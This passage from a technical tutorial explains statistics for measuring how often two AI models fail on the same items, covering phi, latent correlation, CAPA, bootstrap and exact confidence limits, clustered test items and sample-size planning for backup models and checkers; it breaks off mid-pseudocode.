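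This matters when someone compares old models with new ones. If error rates fall from 10% to 1% and phi falls from 0.22 to 0.10, it would be tempting to conclude that the new models have more diverse weaknesses. Under the hidden-score model, they are exactly as alike as before. (Their joint failures have still become much rarer, which is what an operator cares about. But joint failures are also 11 times as common as the product rule predicts, where before they were three times as common.)

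Unequal error rates have a milder effect. For two models with error rates of 5% and 20% and a latent correlation of 0.46, phi is 0.20 and kappa is 0.15.

### Where latent correlation becomes unstable

Latent correlation depends heavily on the smallest cell of the table. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 items:

| Shared failures | Phi | Latent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −1.00 |
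| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

With no shared failures, the hidden-score model fits the table exactly only if the two scores are perfect opposites, which means a latent correlation of −1. Even if the errors are independent, about a third of such samples contain no shared failures, and each would give this same estimate. A common correction adds half a count to the empty cell, which changes the estimate here from −1 to about −0.19. An estimate that changes this much when half a count is added contains very little information.

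Brown and Benedetti (1977), in *On the Mean and Variance of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient*, found significant bias when the smallest cell held fewer than five cases. If two models err independently, a study needs 500 items to expect five shared errors when both error rates are 10%, and 50,000 when both are 1%. The tetrachoric correlation is therefore least reliable for accurate models, where its advantage over phi is greatest.

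Li and Hai had this problem with their committees of language models. They estimated a latent correlation only when both models' approval rates lay between 5% and 95% and at least eight items were available. When their eight frontier models judged a mix of correct and faulty programs, no pair met these conditions on the faulty ones. Among the pairs that qualified in their main analysis, 18% of the estimates came from tables at the limit of possible overlap, and 17% were capped because the calculation found no solution within its range.

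The other weakness is the assumption of normal scores, which more items can't fix. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* and similar work on choosing panels use the same hidden-score model, but a two-by-two table can't confirm it. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data* notes that researchers often assume normality for convenience, and that the estimate can be quite different from the true latent correlation when the assumption fails.

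The 10% error rates and 3% joint error rate in the running table would also arise, without any normal scores, if both models always failed on 2.4% of items and each failed independently with probability 7.8% on the rest. This account fits the data as well as the normal model does, but the two lead to different predictions. If both models improve on ordinary items while the 2.4% stay impossible, the joint error rate cannot fall below 2.4%. The normal model predicts a joint error rate of 0.11% when error rates reach 1%.

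A latent correlation is thus a reasonable way to compare model pairs with different error rates, provided every cell has a decent count. But it is a poor basis for predicting joint failures at unobserved error rates.

### When wrong answers match

The statistics so far don't distinguish between matching and different wrong answers. Suppose the 1,000 items have four options each, and the two models choose the same wrong option on 18 of the 30 items they both miss. The *agreement when both are wrong* is 18/30, or 0.60. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, it would be 0.33. A checker that flags disagreements would catch 12 of the 30 joint failures and let through 18, so the rate of unnoticed failures is 1.8%, lower than the joint failure rate of 3%.

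Kim and colleagues chose this as their main measure because it doesn't count two models as alike just for getting the same questions right. They got similar results with the agreement rate on items that at least one model missed. In the example, that rate is 18/170, or 0.11.

The main drawback of agreement when both models are wrong is that it does not measure how often both are wrong. A pair that fails together on 3 items in 1,000 and always gives the same wrong answer scores 1.0, while a far more dangerous pair that fails together on 200 and gives the same wrong answer on 80 of them scores 0.4. The estimate is also imprecise because it uses only the shared failures, for example, 30 items out of 1,000.

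Random guessing is also a questionable baseline. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and leaving out the passages needed to answer them. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. If models in general choose one wrong option much more often than the others, two models can match far more often than chance without being especially similar to each other. Kim and colleagues make the related point that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so more accurate models may choose them more often.

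Bradley also compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and measured each pair's agreement in standard deviations above chance. The median was 13. Like a p-value, this number depends on both the strength of the effect and the amount of data, and the median pair had about 4,600 shared errors. If every question had ten options, 13 standard deviations would mean that the two models chose the same wrong answer on about 17% of those errors, compared with 11% by chance. A few of these matches came from flawed questions: at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, and in six of those the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

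### CAPA

Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) accounts for both the answers models give and their confidence in them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed it to study AI judges and AI-generated training labels. They criticized kappa for counting two different wrong answers as agreement and for using only each model's top choice. If two models put 49% and 51% on the first of two options, their predictions are almost identical, but kappa treats them as opposite answers.

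CAPA has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. For each item, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over the items. The chance term is

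$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{\text{options} - 1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The second part assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two items that each have two options. The first option is correct on item 1 and the second on item 2.

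| | Model 1's probabilities | Model 2's probabilities | Probability of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | **0.9**, 0.1 | **0.7**, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Item 2 | 0.8, **0.2** | 0.6, **0.4** | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

Bold marks the correct option. The average probability of matching is 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.505. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505)/0.495, or 0.21. Kappa for the same data is 1, because both models' top choices are right on item 1 and wrong on item 2.

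When CAPA is computed from probabilities, a model can score low against an exact copy of itself. Model 2 matches its copy with a probability of only 0.55, which gives a CAPA of 0.09, lower than its score against model 1. Model 1, which is more confident, scores 0.49 against its own copy. These scores make sense if the system samples its answers at random, because a less confident model's answers do vary from one draw to the next. If the system always takes the top choice, two copies of model 2 will fail together every time, and a CAPA of 0.09 would greatly understate how much they share errors.

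When probabilities aren't available, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. With two options, CAPA then equals kappa. In the running table, with four options and 18 matching wrong answers, observed agreement is (830 + 18)/1,000 = 0.848, chance agreement is 0.813, and CAPA is 0.19. CAPA would be 0.25 if the models' wrong answers matched on all 30 questions they both missed. It would still be 0.09 if none matched, because the models are right together more often than chance predicts. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second part of the chance term, because independent models would almost never produce the same wrong text. This would make CAPA 0.20 in the running table.

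CAPA assumes that wrong options are equally attractive, so a wrong answer that many models choose raises its value. It also combines shared successes, shared failures and matching wrong answers into one number, which is not enough to recover the joint error rate. CAPA values are not comparable between pairs of models with different error rates. Li and Hai compared a yes/no version of CAPA with latent correlation and found that it rises steadily with latent correlation only when the error rates stay fixed.

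### Matching the statistic to the decision

Few statistics suit a backup or a checker better than the joint error rate, because it can be compared directly with the failure budget. If the checker passes an answer only when it matches the checker's own, the operator can count only the cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

Voting panels need phi, because phi determines how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. For $m$ models with the same error rate $p$ and an average phi of $\phi$ between pairs, the variance of that share is

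$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\phi\bigr]$$

When nine models have a phi of 0.22, the number that fail has 2.8 times the variance it would have if they were independent. Phi's ceiling isn't a problem here because the formula uses the actual excess of joint failures, not its size relative to a maximum. The variance doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong, because that also depends on how three or more models fail together.

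Whether wrong answers match also affects a plurality vote, where the most common answer wins. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins with two votes when the other three choose different wrong options, but loses three to two when they all choose the same one.

| Decision | Statistic to use | Value in the running table | Main thing it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a backup or checker is good enough | Joint error rate | 0.03 | Whether the errors coincide more than the error rates predict |
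| How much correlation adds to the variance of a vote | Phi | 0.22 | Failures of three or more models together |
| Which of several pairs with different error rates is most alike | Latent correlation | 0.46 | Practical cost of the shared failures; unreliable when a cell is small |
| Whether wrong answers can win a plurality vote | Agreement when both are wrong, alongside the joint error rate | 0.60, if 18 of the 30 match | Whether a tempting wrong option explains the match |

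## Putting a confidence interval on one pair's correlation

The running table's phi of 0.22 and joint error rate of 3% come from one sample of 1,000 items, and another sample would give somewhat different values. The joint error rate is a single proportion, so its standard error is easy to calculate. Phi depends on three proportions, and the simplest way to estimate its uncertainty is to simulate drawing new samples.

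### The bootstrap

This method, called the *bootstrap*, treats the observed items as a stand-in for the population they came from. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, apply it to kappa, and it works the same way for phi:

1. List the 1,000 items, with both models' results for an item on the same row.
2. Draw 1,000 rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
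3. Calculate phi and the joint error rate from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 values of each statistic and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of its 95% interval.

For the running table, this gives intervals of about 0.13 to 0.31 for phi and 2.0% to 4.1% for the joint error rate. Even the low end for phi is above 0.11, the margin in the customer-query example, so this pair very probably shares too many errors for that system.

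Resampling has to keep the two results on each row together. Drawing A's and B's results separately would break the pairing, and the resampled phi would centre on zero whatever the data.

Intervals like these can be too wide to support a ranking. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that scores 52 image models by their kappa with human observers, and every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. The broader finding, that people's errors are more similar to each other's than to any model's, still held. In their simulations, the interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and wider for very accurate models.

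### Why the usual standard error is too small

A common shortcut takes the standard error of phi to be $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.032 for 1,000 items. That would put phi between 0.16 and 0.28, a noticeably narrower interval than the bootstrap's. The shortcut is right only when the errors are independent. If both models have error rate $p$, the large-sample standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\phi) \approx \sqrt{\frac{(1-\phi)\,\bigl[1+\phi+k\phi(1-\phi/2)\bigr]}{n}}, \qquad k=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

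When phi is zero, this reduces to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When phi is positive, the term with $k$ matters, and $k$ grows quickly as errors become rarer:

| Error rate of each model | $k$ | Standard error of phi (1,000 items, phi = 0.22) | Multiple of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.031 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 0.045 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17 | 0.060 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 97 | 0.126 | 4.0 |

The reason is that phi for accurate models depends mostly on a small count, the number of shared failures. Independence predicts 10 of them in the running table, and a count of that size typically varies by about 3 from sample to sample. The actual count is 30, which varies by about 5. (Samples that happen to catch more shared failures also have higher error rates, which cancels part of the extra variation in phi but not all of it.)

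The shortcut standard error works for testing whether phi is zero, because that test assumes independence, but not for showing that phi lies below a margin. For two models with 10% error rates and a true phi of 0.11, the correct standard error is 0.041, about 28% larger than the shortcut gives. Using the shortcut here raises the chance of wrongly concluding that phi is below the margin.

Geirhos and colleagues note that later work found the original approximate interval for kappa to be wrong, and they used simulation instead.

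Neither the formula nor the bootstrap is very reliable in the bottom row of the table, where 1,000 items would produce only two or three shared failures. Klein and colleagues found that the bootstrap underestimates kappa for very accurate models in small samples, because kappa is zero in any resample where one of the models makes no errors.

### Exact limits for the joint error rate

*Clopper-Pearson* limits for the joint error rate are calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so they don't need a large-sample approximation. The upper limit is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 30 shared failures in 1,000 items, the 95% limits are 2.0% and 4.3%.

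Such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, doesn't guarantee this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test scores with known true accuracies, and the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. Coverage is lower when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated samples of 20 cases with a true rate of 95%, and intervals from both the formula and the percentile bootstrap contained that rate only 66% of the time.

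Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too cautious and prefer slightly narrower alternatives. For a claim that two models rarely fail together, an interval that is a little too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

The exact upper limit has a very simple form when there are no shared failures. If the true joint error rate is $J$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent items is $(1-J)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% limit:

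$$J_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.)

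### When two models share no errors at all

Suppose two models attempt 300 items, each misses 15, and they never miss the same one. Both have a 5% error rate, and phi is −0.05. They could still share errors on items outside this sample.

By the rule of three, the joint error rate could still be as high as 1%, four times the 0.25% expected if errors were independent. The corresponding upper limit on phi is (0.01 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.16.

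| True phi | Joint error rate | Chance of no shared failures in 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 0.49% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.73% | 11% |
| 0.16 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A pair with a true phi of 0.1 has nearly three times the joint error rate of an independent pair, but about one study in nine would still find no shared failures. That result is only about four times as likely under independence as under a phi of 0.1, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give a phi of 0.1 a probability of about one in five.

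Finding no cases of an event is weaker evidence when the event is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds that the true harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. By contrast, 299 trials without harm are enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

The bootstrap fails here because no item in the data has both models wrong. No resample can contain such an item, however many resamples are drawn, so the interval for the joint error rate runs from 0% to 0%. The interval for phi runs from about −0.07 to −0.03, which would rule out independence as well as every positive correlation. The standard-error formula also fails, because it gives a standard error of zero when the observed share is zero.

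To fix this kind of problem, Anglin proposes adding one imaginary case to each cell of the table before resampling. The four counts become 1, 16, 16 and 271, and the upper end of the bootstrap interval for the joint error rate becomes about 1.0%, close to the exact limit. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that also adds one to each cell, and it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.98%. The method assumes that all combinations of the four rates are equally plausible, so the expected joint error rate before seeing any data is 25%. That assumption is hard to defend for models this accurate, but it happens to do little harm here.

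A limit of 1% would satisfy an operator with a 2% failure budget, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two error rates and quoting 0.25%.

The limit of 0.16 for phi is also less reliable than the limit for the joint error rate, because it assumes that both models' true error rates are exactly 5%. Fifteen misses in 300 are also compatible with a true error rate of 3%. If both models had that error rate, a joint error rate of 1% would give a phi of 0.31.

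### Testing independence with small counts

*Fisher's exact test* holds both models' error totals fixed. Suppose models A and B each make 10 errors on the same 100 items. If their errors are independent, B's errors are equally likely to fall on any 10 items, and the one-sided p-value is the share of those placements with at least as many shared errors as observed. Three shared errors give a p-value of 0.060, and four give 0.008.

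The test is valid even though nobody fixes the totals in advance in real testing, because under independence all placements are equally likely whatever the totals are. But it loses some power. With these totals, a researcher can reject independence only at four or more shared failures, which happens 0.8% of the time when the errors are independent, far below the permitted 5%. Bowyer and colleagues also found Fisher's test too conservative when they used it to compare two models' accuracies.

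A *permutation test* shuffles B's results across the items thousands of times, recalculates phi after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled phi is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling keeps both error totals fixed, so with right/wrong records and a one-sided question, this approximates Fisher's test. Its advantage is that the same shuffle also works for CAPA or for the number of matching wrong answers.

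Klein and colleagues use a simulation that fixes only the number of items. In each round, it draws an error rate for each model from the range the data make plausible, generates independent results at those rates, and calculates kappa. This allows for uncertainty about the error rates. The first 100-item example treated those rates as known, so its p-values differ from Fisher's.

Some popular tests for paired results test whether two models are equally accurate, not whether their errors are independent. *evalci* offers two of these, McNemar's test and a permutation test that flips the sign of the difference between two models' scores on an item. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one model gets wrong. The running table has 70 such items for each model, so the test finds no difference. Fisher's test, which does test independence, gives a p-value below one in ten million on the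 same table.

### Items that come in groups

All of these methods assume that items are drawn independently, but in many test sets they are not. Several questions may share a reading passage, a template may generate dozens of near-copies, or a model may attempt the same item repeatedly. One confusing passage can cause both models to fail the same five questions, and those five shared failures provide less information than five from separate passages.

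The loss depends on the *intraclass correlation*, $r$, which is the correlation between results on two items from the same group. With groups of equal size $m$, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Suppose the running table's 1,000 items are 200 passages with five questions each, and the intraclass correlation of joint errors is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 items carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. The standard error of the joint error rate rises from 0.54 to 0.80 percentage points, and the large-sample interval widens from 1.9–4.1% to 1.4–4.6%.

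Recent measurements show that the correction for groups can be large. Miller compared standard errors with and without it on three language-model tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gave a model each short scenario 30 times. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the records an AI agent writes for itself, covered each fact ten times in one set of runs.

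| Source | Data | Correct standard error as a multiple of the naive one |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | RACE-H: 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages | 1.1 |
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | 360 runs on 36 facts | 1.3 |
| Miller | MGSM: 250 maths problems in ten languages each | 1.9 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 answers to 120 prompts | 2.4 |
| Miller | DROP: 9,622 questions on 588 passages | 3.1 |
| *GYROval* | 6,750 runs of 225 scenarios | 5.5 |

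These figures are for accuracy and similar averages. Joint errors may cluster more or less than single-model errors, so a study of shared errors needs its own estimate.

Templated test sets can be just as misleading about sample size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates 6,690 questions from 120 rules, an average of 56 per rule. If the intraclass correlation within each rule were 0.5, those questions would be worth only about 240 independent ones.

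Ignoring groups can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Anglin simulated classifiers with a true success rate of 90% on texts from 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts from each. The intraclass correlation was only about 0.11, yet 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

### Resampling whole groups

The remedy for phi is to bootstrap whole groups instead of single items. Each resample draws as many groups as the data contain, with replacement, and keeps every item, both models' results and all repeated runs within each group. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which tests whether models' explanations reflect what influenced their answers, does this for a phi-type correlation. Each source example has several altered versions, so the bootstrap draws source examples together with all their versions.

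The analyst has to decide what counts as a group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all their answers, which reduces one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 groups. Counting the paraphrases separately would have more than doubled the apparent number of independent prompts.

For the joint error rate, Miller's corrected standard error is an alternative to resampling. Score each item $s = 1$ if both models are wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar s$ be the average. The formula adds the products of deviations for every pair of items in the same group:

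$$\text{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\;\sum_{i \neq j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)}$$

If shared failures tend to cluster, the added term is positive and the interval widens. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends corrected standard errors over the bootstrap for grouped questions, citing simulations in which they were more accurate. But Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected formula also gives intervals that are too narrow on small datasets.

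A *mixed model* estimates the variation between groups directly, but Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, reports that it can estimate this variation as zero when fitted to weakly grouped right/wrong data. It then gives the same answer as an analysis that ignores the groups.

The group bootstrap needs a fair number of groups too. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, its 95% intervals succeeded less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. A *hierarchical bootstrap*, which draws people and then redraws texts within each person, did better. With 20 people and Anglin's added imaginary cases, the hierarchical bootstrap succeeded 94.7% of the time and the group bootstrap 91.7%.

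In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, widening the interval for a difference by the design effect gave −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. A bootstrap that resampled whole facts gave 0.006 to 0.241, which just excludes it. The paper favors the bootstrap because it uses the statistic itself, while the design effect is a rule of thumb. That is reasonable, but with only 36 facts the bootstrap interval may be slightly too narrow, so it would be safer to treat whether the difference is above zero as an open question.

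Grouping is hardest to handle when there are no shared failures. Suppose the 300 items in the earlier example come from 60 passages with five questions each. The intraclass correlation of joint errors can't be estimated, because every item has the same value, zero. If joint errors on a passage's questions are independent, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. If they always occur on all five questions or none, the data contain only 60 independent cases and the limit is about 3/60, or 5%. Only evidence from outside the sample can narrow that range.

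Repeated runs can create the same false confidence. Running both models ten times on 300 separate items gives 3,000 rows, and applying the rule of three as if those rows were independent would put the upper limit at 0.1%. If every run repeats the first, the study still has only 300 independent cases, and the limit is still 1%.

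## How many items are needed

How many items a study needs depends on whether it aims to detect a correlation between two models' errors, estimate its size, or show that it lies below a tolerance margin. For accurate models, the number also depends heavily on how often both fail on the same item, because those few items provide most of the information. The figures below assume independent items. For grouped items, the required number is the figure given multiplied by the design effect.

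### Detecting a correlation

If two models err independently, phi has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a two-sided 5% test rejects independence when phi is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get that result 80% of the time, the true phi must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Solving $\phi = 2.80/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{\phi^2}$$

| True phi | Items for 80% power | Items for 95% power |
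|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 5,200 |
| 0.10 | 785 | 1,300 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 325 |
| 0.30 | 87 | 144 |

Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) lists the same 785 items for a two-by-two table with a correlation of 0.1. To detect a difference of about 0.1 between the small correlations of two pairs of models, it lists 1,573 items for each pair, if the pairs attempt separate items.

The 80% power target is also Cohen's convention. It allows a 20% chance of missing a real effect, four times the 5% limit on false positives. That may suit a psychologist looking for new effects, but for someone choosing a backup model, missing a correlation is the more dangerous mistake. Cutting the chance of missing it from 20% to 5% takes about two-thirds more items.

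A study with enough items to detect a large correlation may have too few to detect a small one. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark that scores models' explanations against experts' criteria, found mostly non-significant correlations between those scores and accuracy, with 100 examples per task. The paper attributes this to a genuine absence of association, because its test had 86% power to detect a correlation of 0.30. But the test had only 17% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, so the results are decent evidence against correlations of 0.3 but provide little evidence about correlations of 0.1.

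The detection formula also fails when errors are rare, because it uses the standard error that holds under independence. With 785 items and a true phi of 0.1, power is about 75% if both models have 10% error rates. If both have 1% error rates, the power of Fisher's exact test is only about 30%. Each model would then make about eight errors, and on average they would share less than one.

### Estimating the correlation to a chosen width

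To get a 95% interval of phi plus or minus $h$, set 1.96 standard errors equal to $h$. For two models with the same error rate $p$, the large-sample standard error given earlier leads to

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2 (1-\phi)\,\bigl[1+\phi+k\phi(1-\phi/2)\bigr], \qquad k=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here are the items needed for an interval 0.2 wide, meaning phi plus or minus 0.1. Halving the width takes four times as many.

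| Error rate of each model | True phi 0 | True phi 0.2 | True phi 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 384 | 411 | 343 |
| 10% | 384 | 762 | 800 |
| 5% | 384 | 1,312 | 1,516 |
| 1% | 384 | 5,735 | 7,276 |

The 384 in the bottom row is meaningless in practice. The formula works only when there are a reasonable number of joint errors, and with 1% error rates and independent errors, there is a 96% chance that 384 items contain none.

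Standard sample-size tables for correlations leave out the error rate. *Sample size determination for correlations* (2024), for instance, covers correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and interval widths from 0.1 to 0.5. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh and Hutson, 2021) gives a variance for two normally distributed variables that falls as the correlation rises. That variance implies about 220 items for an interval 0.2 wide around a correlation of 0.5, but two models with 5% error rates need seven times as many.

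Published sample sizes for kappa also need careful reading. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 784 observations for a kappa of 0.7, a 50% outcome rate and a "precision" of 0.05. The guide describes this precision as the width of the interval, but 784 observations give an interval of plus or minus 0.05, which is 0.1 wide. At a 10% error rate, an interval 0.1 wide would take about 2,280 items.

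*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a validation study of dental software, planned its sample with a simpler formula that treats chance agreement as fixed:

$$h \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n(1-P_e)^2}}$$

Here $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ is chance agreement. In the running table, $P_o$ is 0.86 and $P_e$ is 0.82, and this formula overstates the standard error as 0.061 instead of 0.045. A team using it would test 1.8 times as many items as necessary.

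Another option is to estimate B's error rate on the items that A gets wrong. This rate is an ordinary proportion, so the tables for a single classifier apply. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) calculate in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* that an interval 0.1 wide around a success rate of 90% requires 141 test cases, or 153 if the rate turns out to be 89%. If A has a 10% error rate and B succeeds on about 90% of the items A gets wrong, about 1,410 items are needed to obtain 141 of A's errors.

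Very small item sets can't give a useful estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* describes its correlations on one 15-item set as imprecise. Even for normally distributed scores, an observed correlation of 0.5 on 15 items is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

### Showing that the correlation is below a margin

For a checker or backup, the aim is usually to show that phi lies below a margin $m$ that the team derived from its failure budget. A one-sided 5% test puts 1.645 in place of 1.96. If the true phi is zero, 80% power takes

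$$n \approx \frac{6.18}{m^2}$$

If the true phi isn't zero, its distance from the margin, $m-\phi$, replaces $m$. A true phi of half the margin therefore requires four times as many items as a true phi of zero.

| Margin | Items if true phi is 0 | Items if true phi is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,470 | 9,890 |
| 0.10 | 618 | 2,470 |
| 0.20 | 155 | 618 |

The second column is the optimistic case, since a true phi of exactly zero is unlikely.

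Testing both sides takes somewhat more items. For bounds of ±0.1, Shieh and Hutson calculate 850 items if the true correlation is 0 and 2,440 if it is 0.05. They also show that the usual pair of one-sided tests can't succeed with fewer than 279 items, because even an observed correlation of zero would be too uncertain.

The usual test cannot pass when the sample is too small, so Shieh and Hutson propose tests that can pass with any sample size while still limiting wrong passes to 5%. With 25 observations and bounds of ±0.1, one version passes when the observed correlation is within about 0.015 of zero. This happens 5.2% of the time when the true correlation is zero and 5% of the time when it is at either bound, so a pass is almost no evidence that the correlation is small. It therefore seems better to use the usual test, which does not pass such samples.

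### Counting the expected joint errors

The short formulas give the same sample size for every error rate, but a phi of 0.1 means very different things at different error rates. A better starting point is the number of joint errors expected if the models were independent, $n\,p_A p_B$.

A useful target is enough items to expect ten joint errors if the models' errors are independent. A study of that size has about 79% power to show that the joint error rate is less than twice what the product rule predicts. It shows this if it finds 12 or fewer joint errors, as in the earlier 1,000-item example. For similar power, a study needs about three expected joint errors to show that the rate is less than three times the prediction, and about 33 to show that it is less than 1.5 times.

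| Error rate of each model | Items for ten expected joint errors | Phi at which the joint error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 111 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01 |

At a 1% error rate, the short formula for a margin of 0.1 gives 618 items, which is too few. That margin corresponds to a joint error rate of 0.109%, but with 618 items the upper limit on the joint error rate is about 0.48% even if the study finds no joint errors. The study needs about 2,750 items to bring that limit down to 0.109%, and at that size it succeeds only if it finds no joint errors.

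Measures that don't depend on phi lead to the same conclusion. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, calculate that detecting an odds ratio of 3 between two equal groups takes 116 cases when the outcome rate is 50% and 200 when it is 10%. The number rises much faster when both variables become rare, as errors do when both models are accurate. By the 7.85 formula, detecting the same odds ratio takes about 110 items when both error rates are 50%, 430 when both are 10%, and 21,600 when both are 1%.

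### One margin, four calculations

In the customer-query example, each model has a 10% error rate and the failure budget is 2%, which allows a phi of up to 0.11. Suppose the errors are independent and the team wants 80% power to show that the pair is within budget.

The short formula gives 6.18/0.11², or 511 items. Because it ignores the 28% larger standard error at the margin, a pair that is exactly at the margin has about a 10% chance of passing instead of 5%. Using the larger standard error for that part of the calculation gives

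$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\times 1.28 + 0.84}{0.11}\right)^2 \approx 720$$

The team could instead test B's error rate on A's errors. A joint error rate of 2% means that B fails on 20% of A's errors, compared with 10% under independence. The number of A's errors needed to tell these rates apart is

$$n_A \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8}+0.84\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}}{0.2-0.1}\right)^2 \approx 83$$

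A errs on one item in ten, so collecting 83 of its errors takes about 830 items. The pair passes if B fails on 10 or fewer of those 83 items.

Finally, the team can test the joint error rate directly. Replacing 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.02 and 0.01 in the same formula gives 986 items.

| Calculation | Items | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula for phi | 511 | Larger standard error at the margin |
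| Phi with the standard error at the margin | 720 | Lopsided distribution of small counts |
| B's error rate on A's errors | 830 | Uncertainty about A's error rate |
| Joint error rate | 986 | Any prior knowledge of the two error rates |

The third calculation is safe only if A's error rate is well established. If A's true error rate is 12%, a pair in which B fails on 20% of A's errors has a joint error rate of 2.4%, which is over budget. The number of errors A makes in 830 items also varies, typically between 66 and 100, so the team should keep adding items until it has 83 of A's errors. Measuring the joint error rate takes more items than the other methods but relies on fewer assumptions.

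All four figures hold only if the errors are independent. If phi is 0.05, the joint error rate is 1.45%, which is still within budget, but a study with 1,000 items would have only a 31% chance of showing this. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,600 items.

### Finding power by simulation

A simulation can replace all of these formulas. It generates many imaginary studies from an assumed correlation, applies the planned test to each one, and counts how many pass:

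```
choose n, p_A, p_B, true_phi, budget

J = p_A*p_B + true_phi * sqrt(p_A*(1-p_A) * p_B*(1-p_B))

both_wrong  = J
only_A      = p_A - J
only_B      = p_B - J
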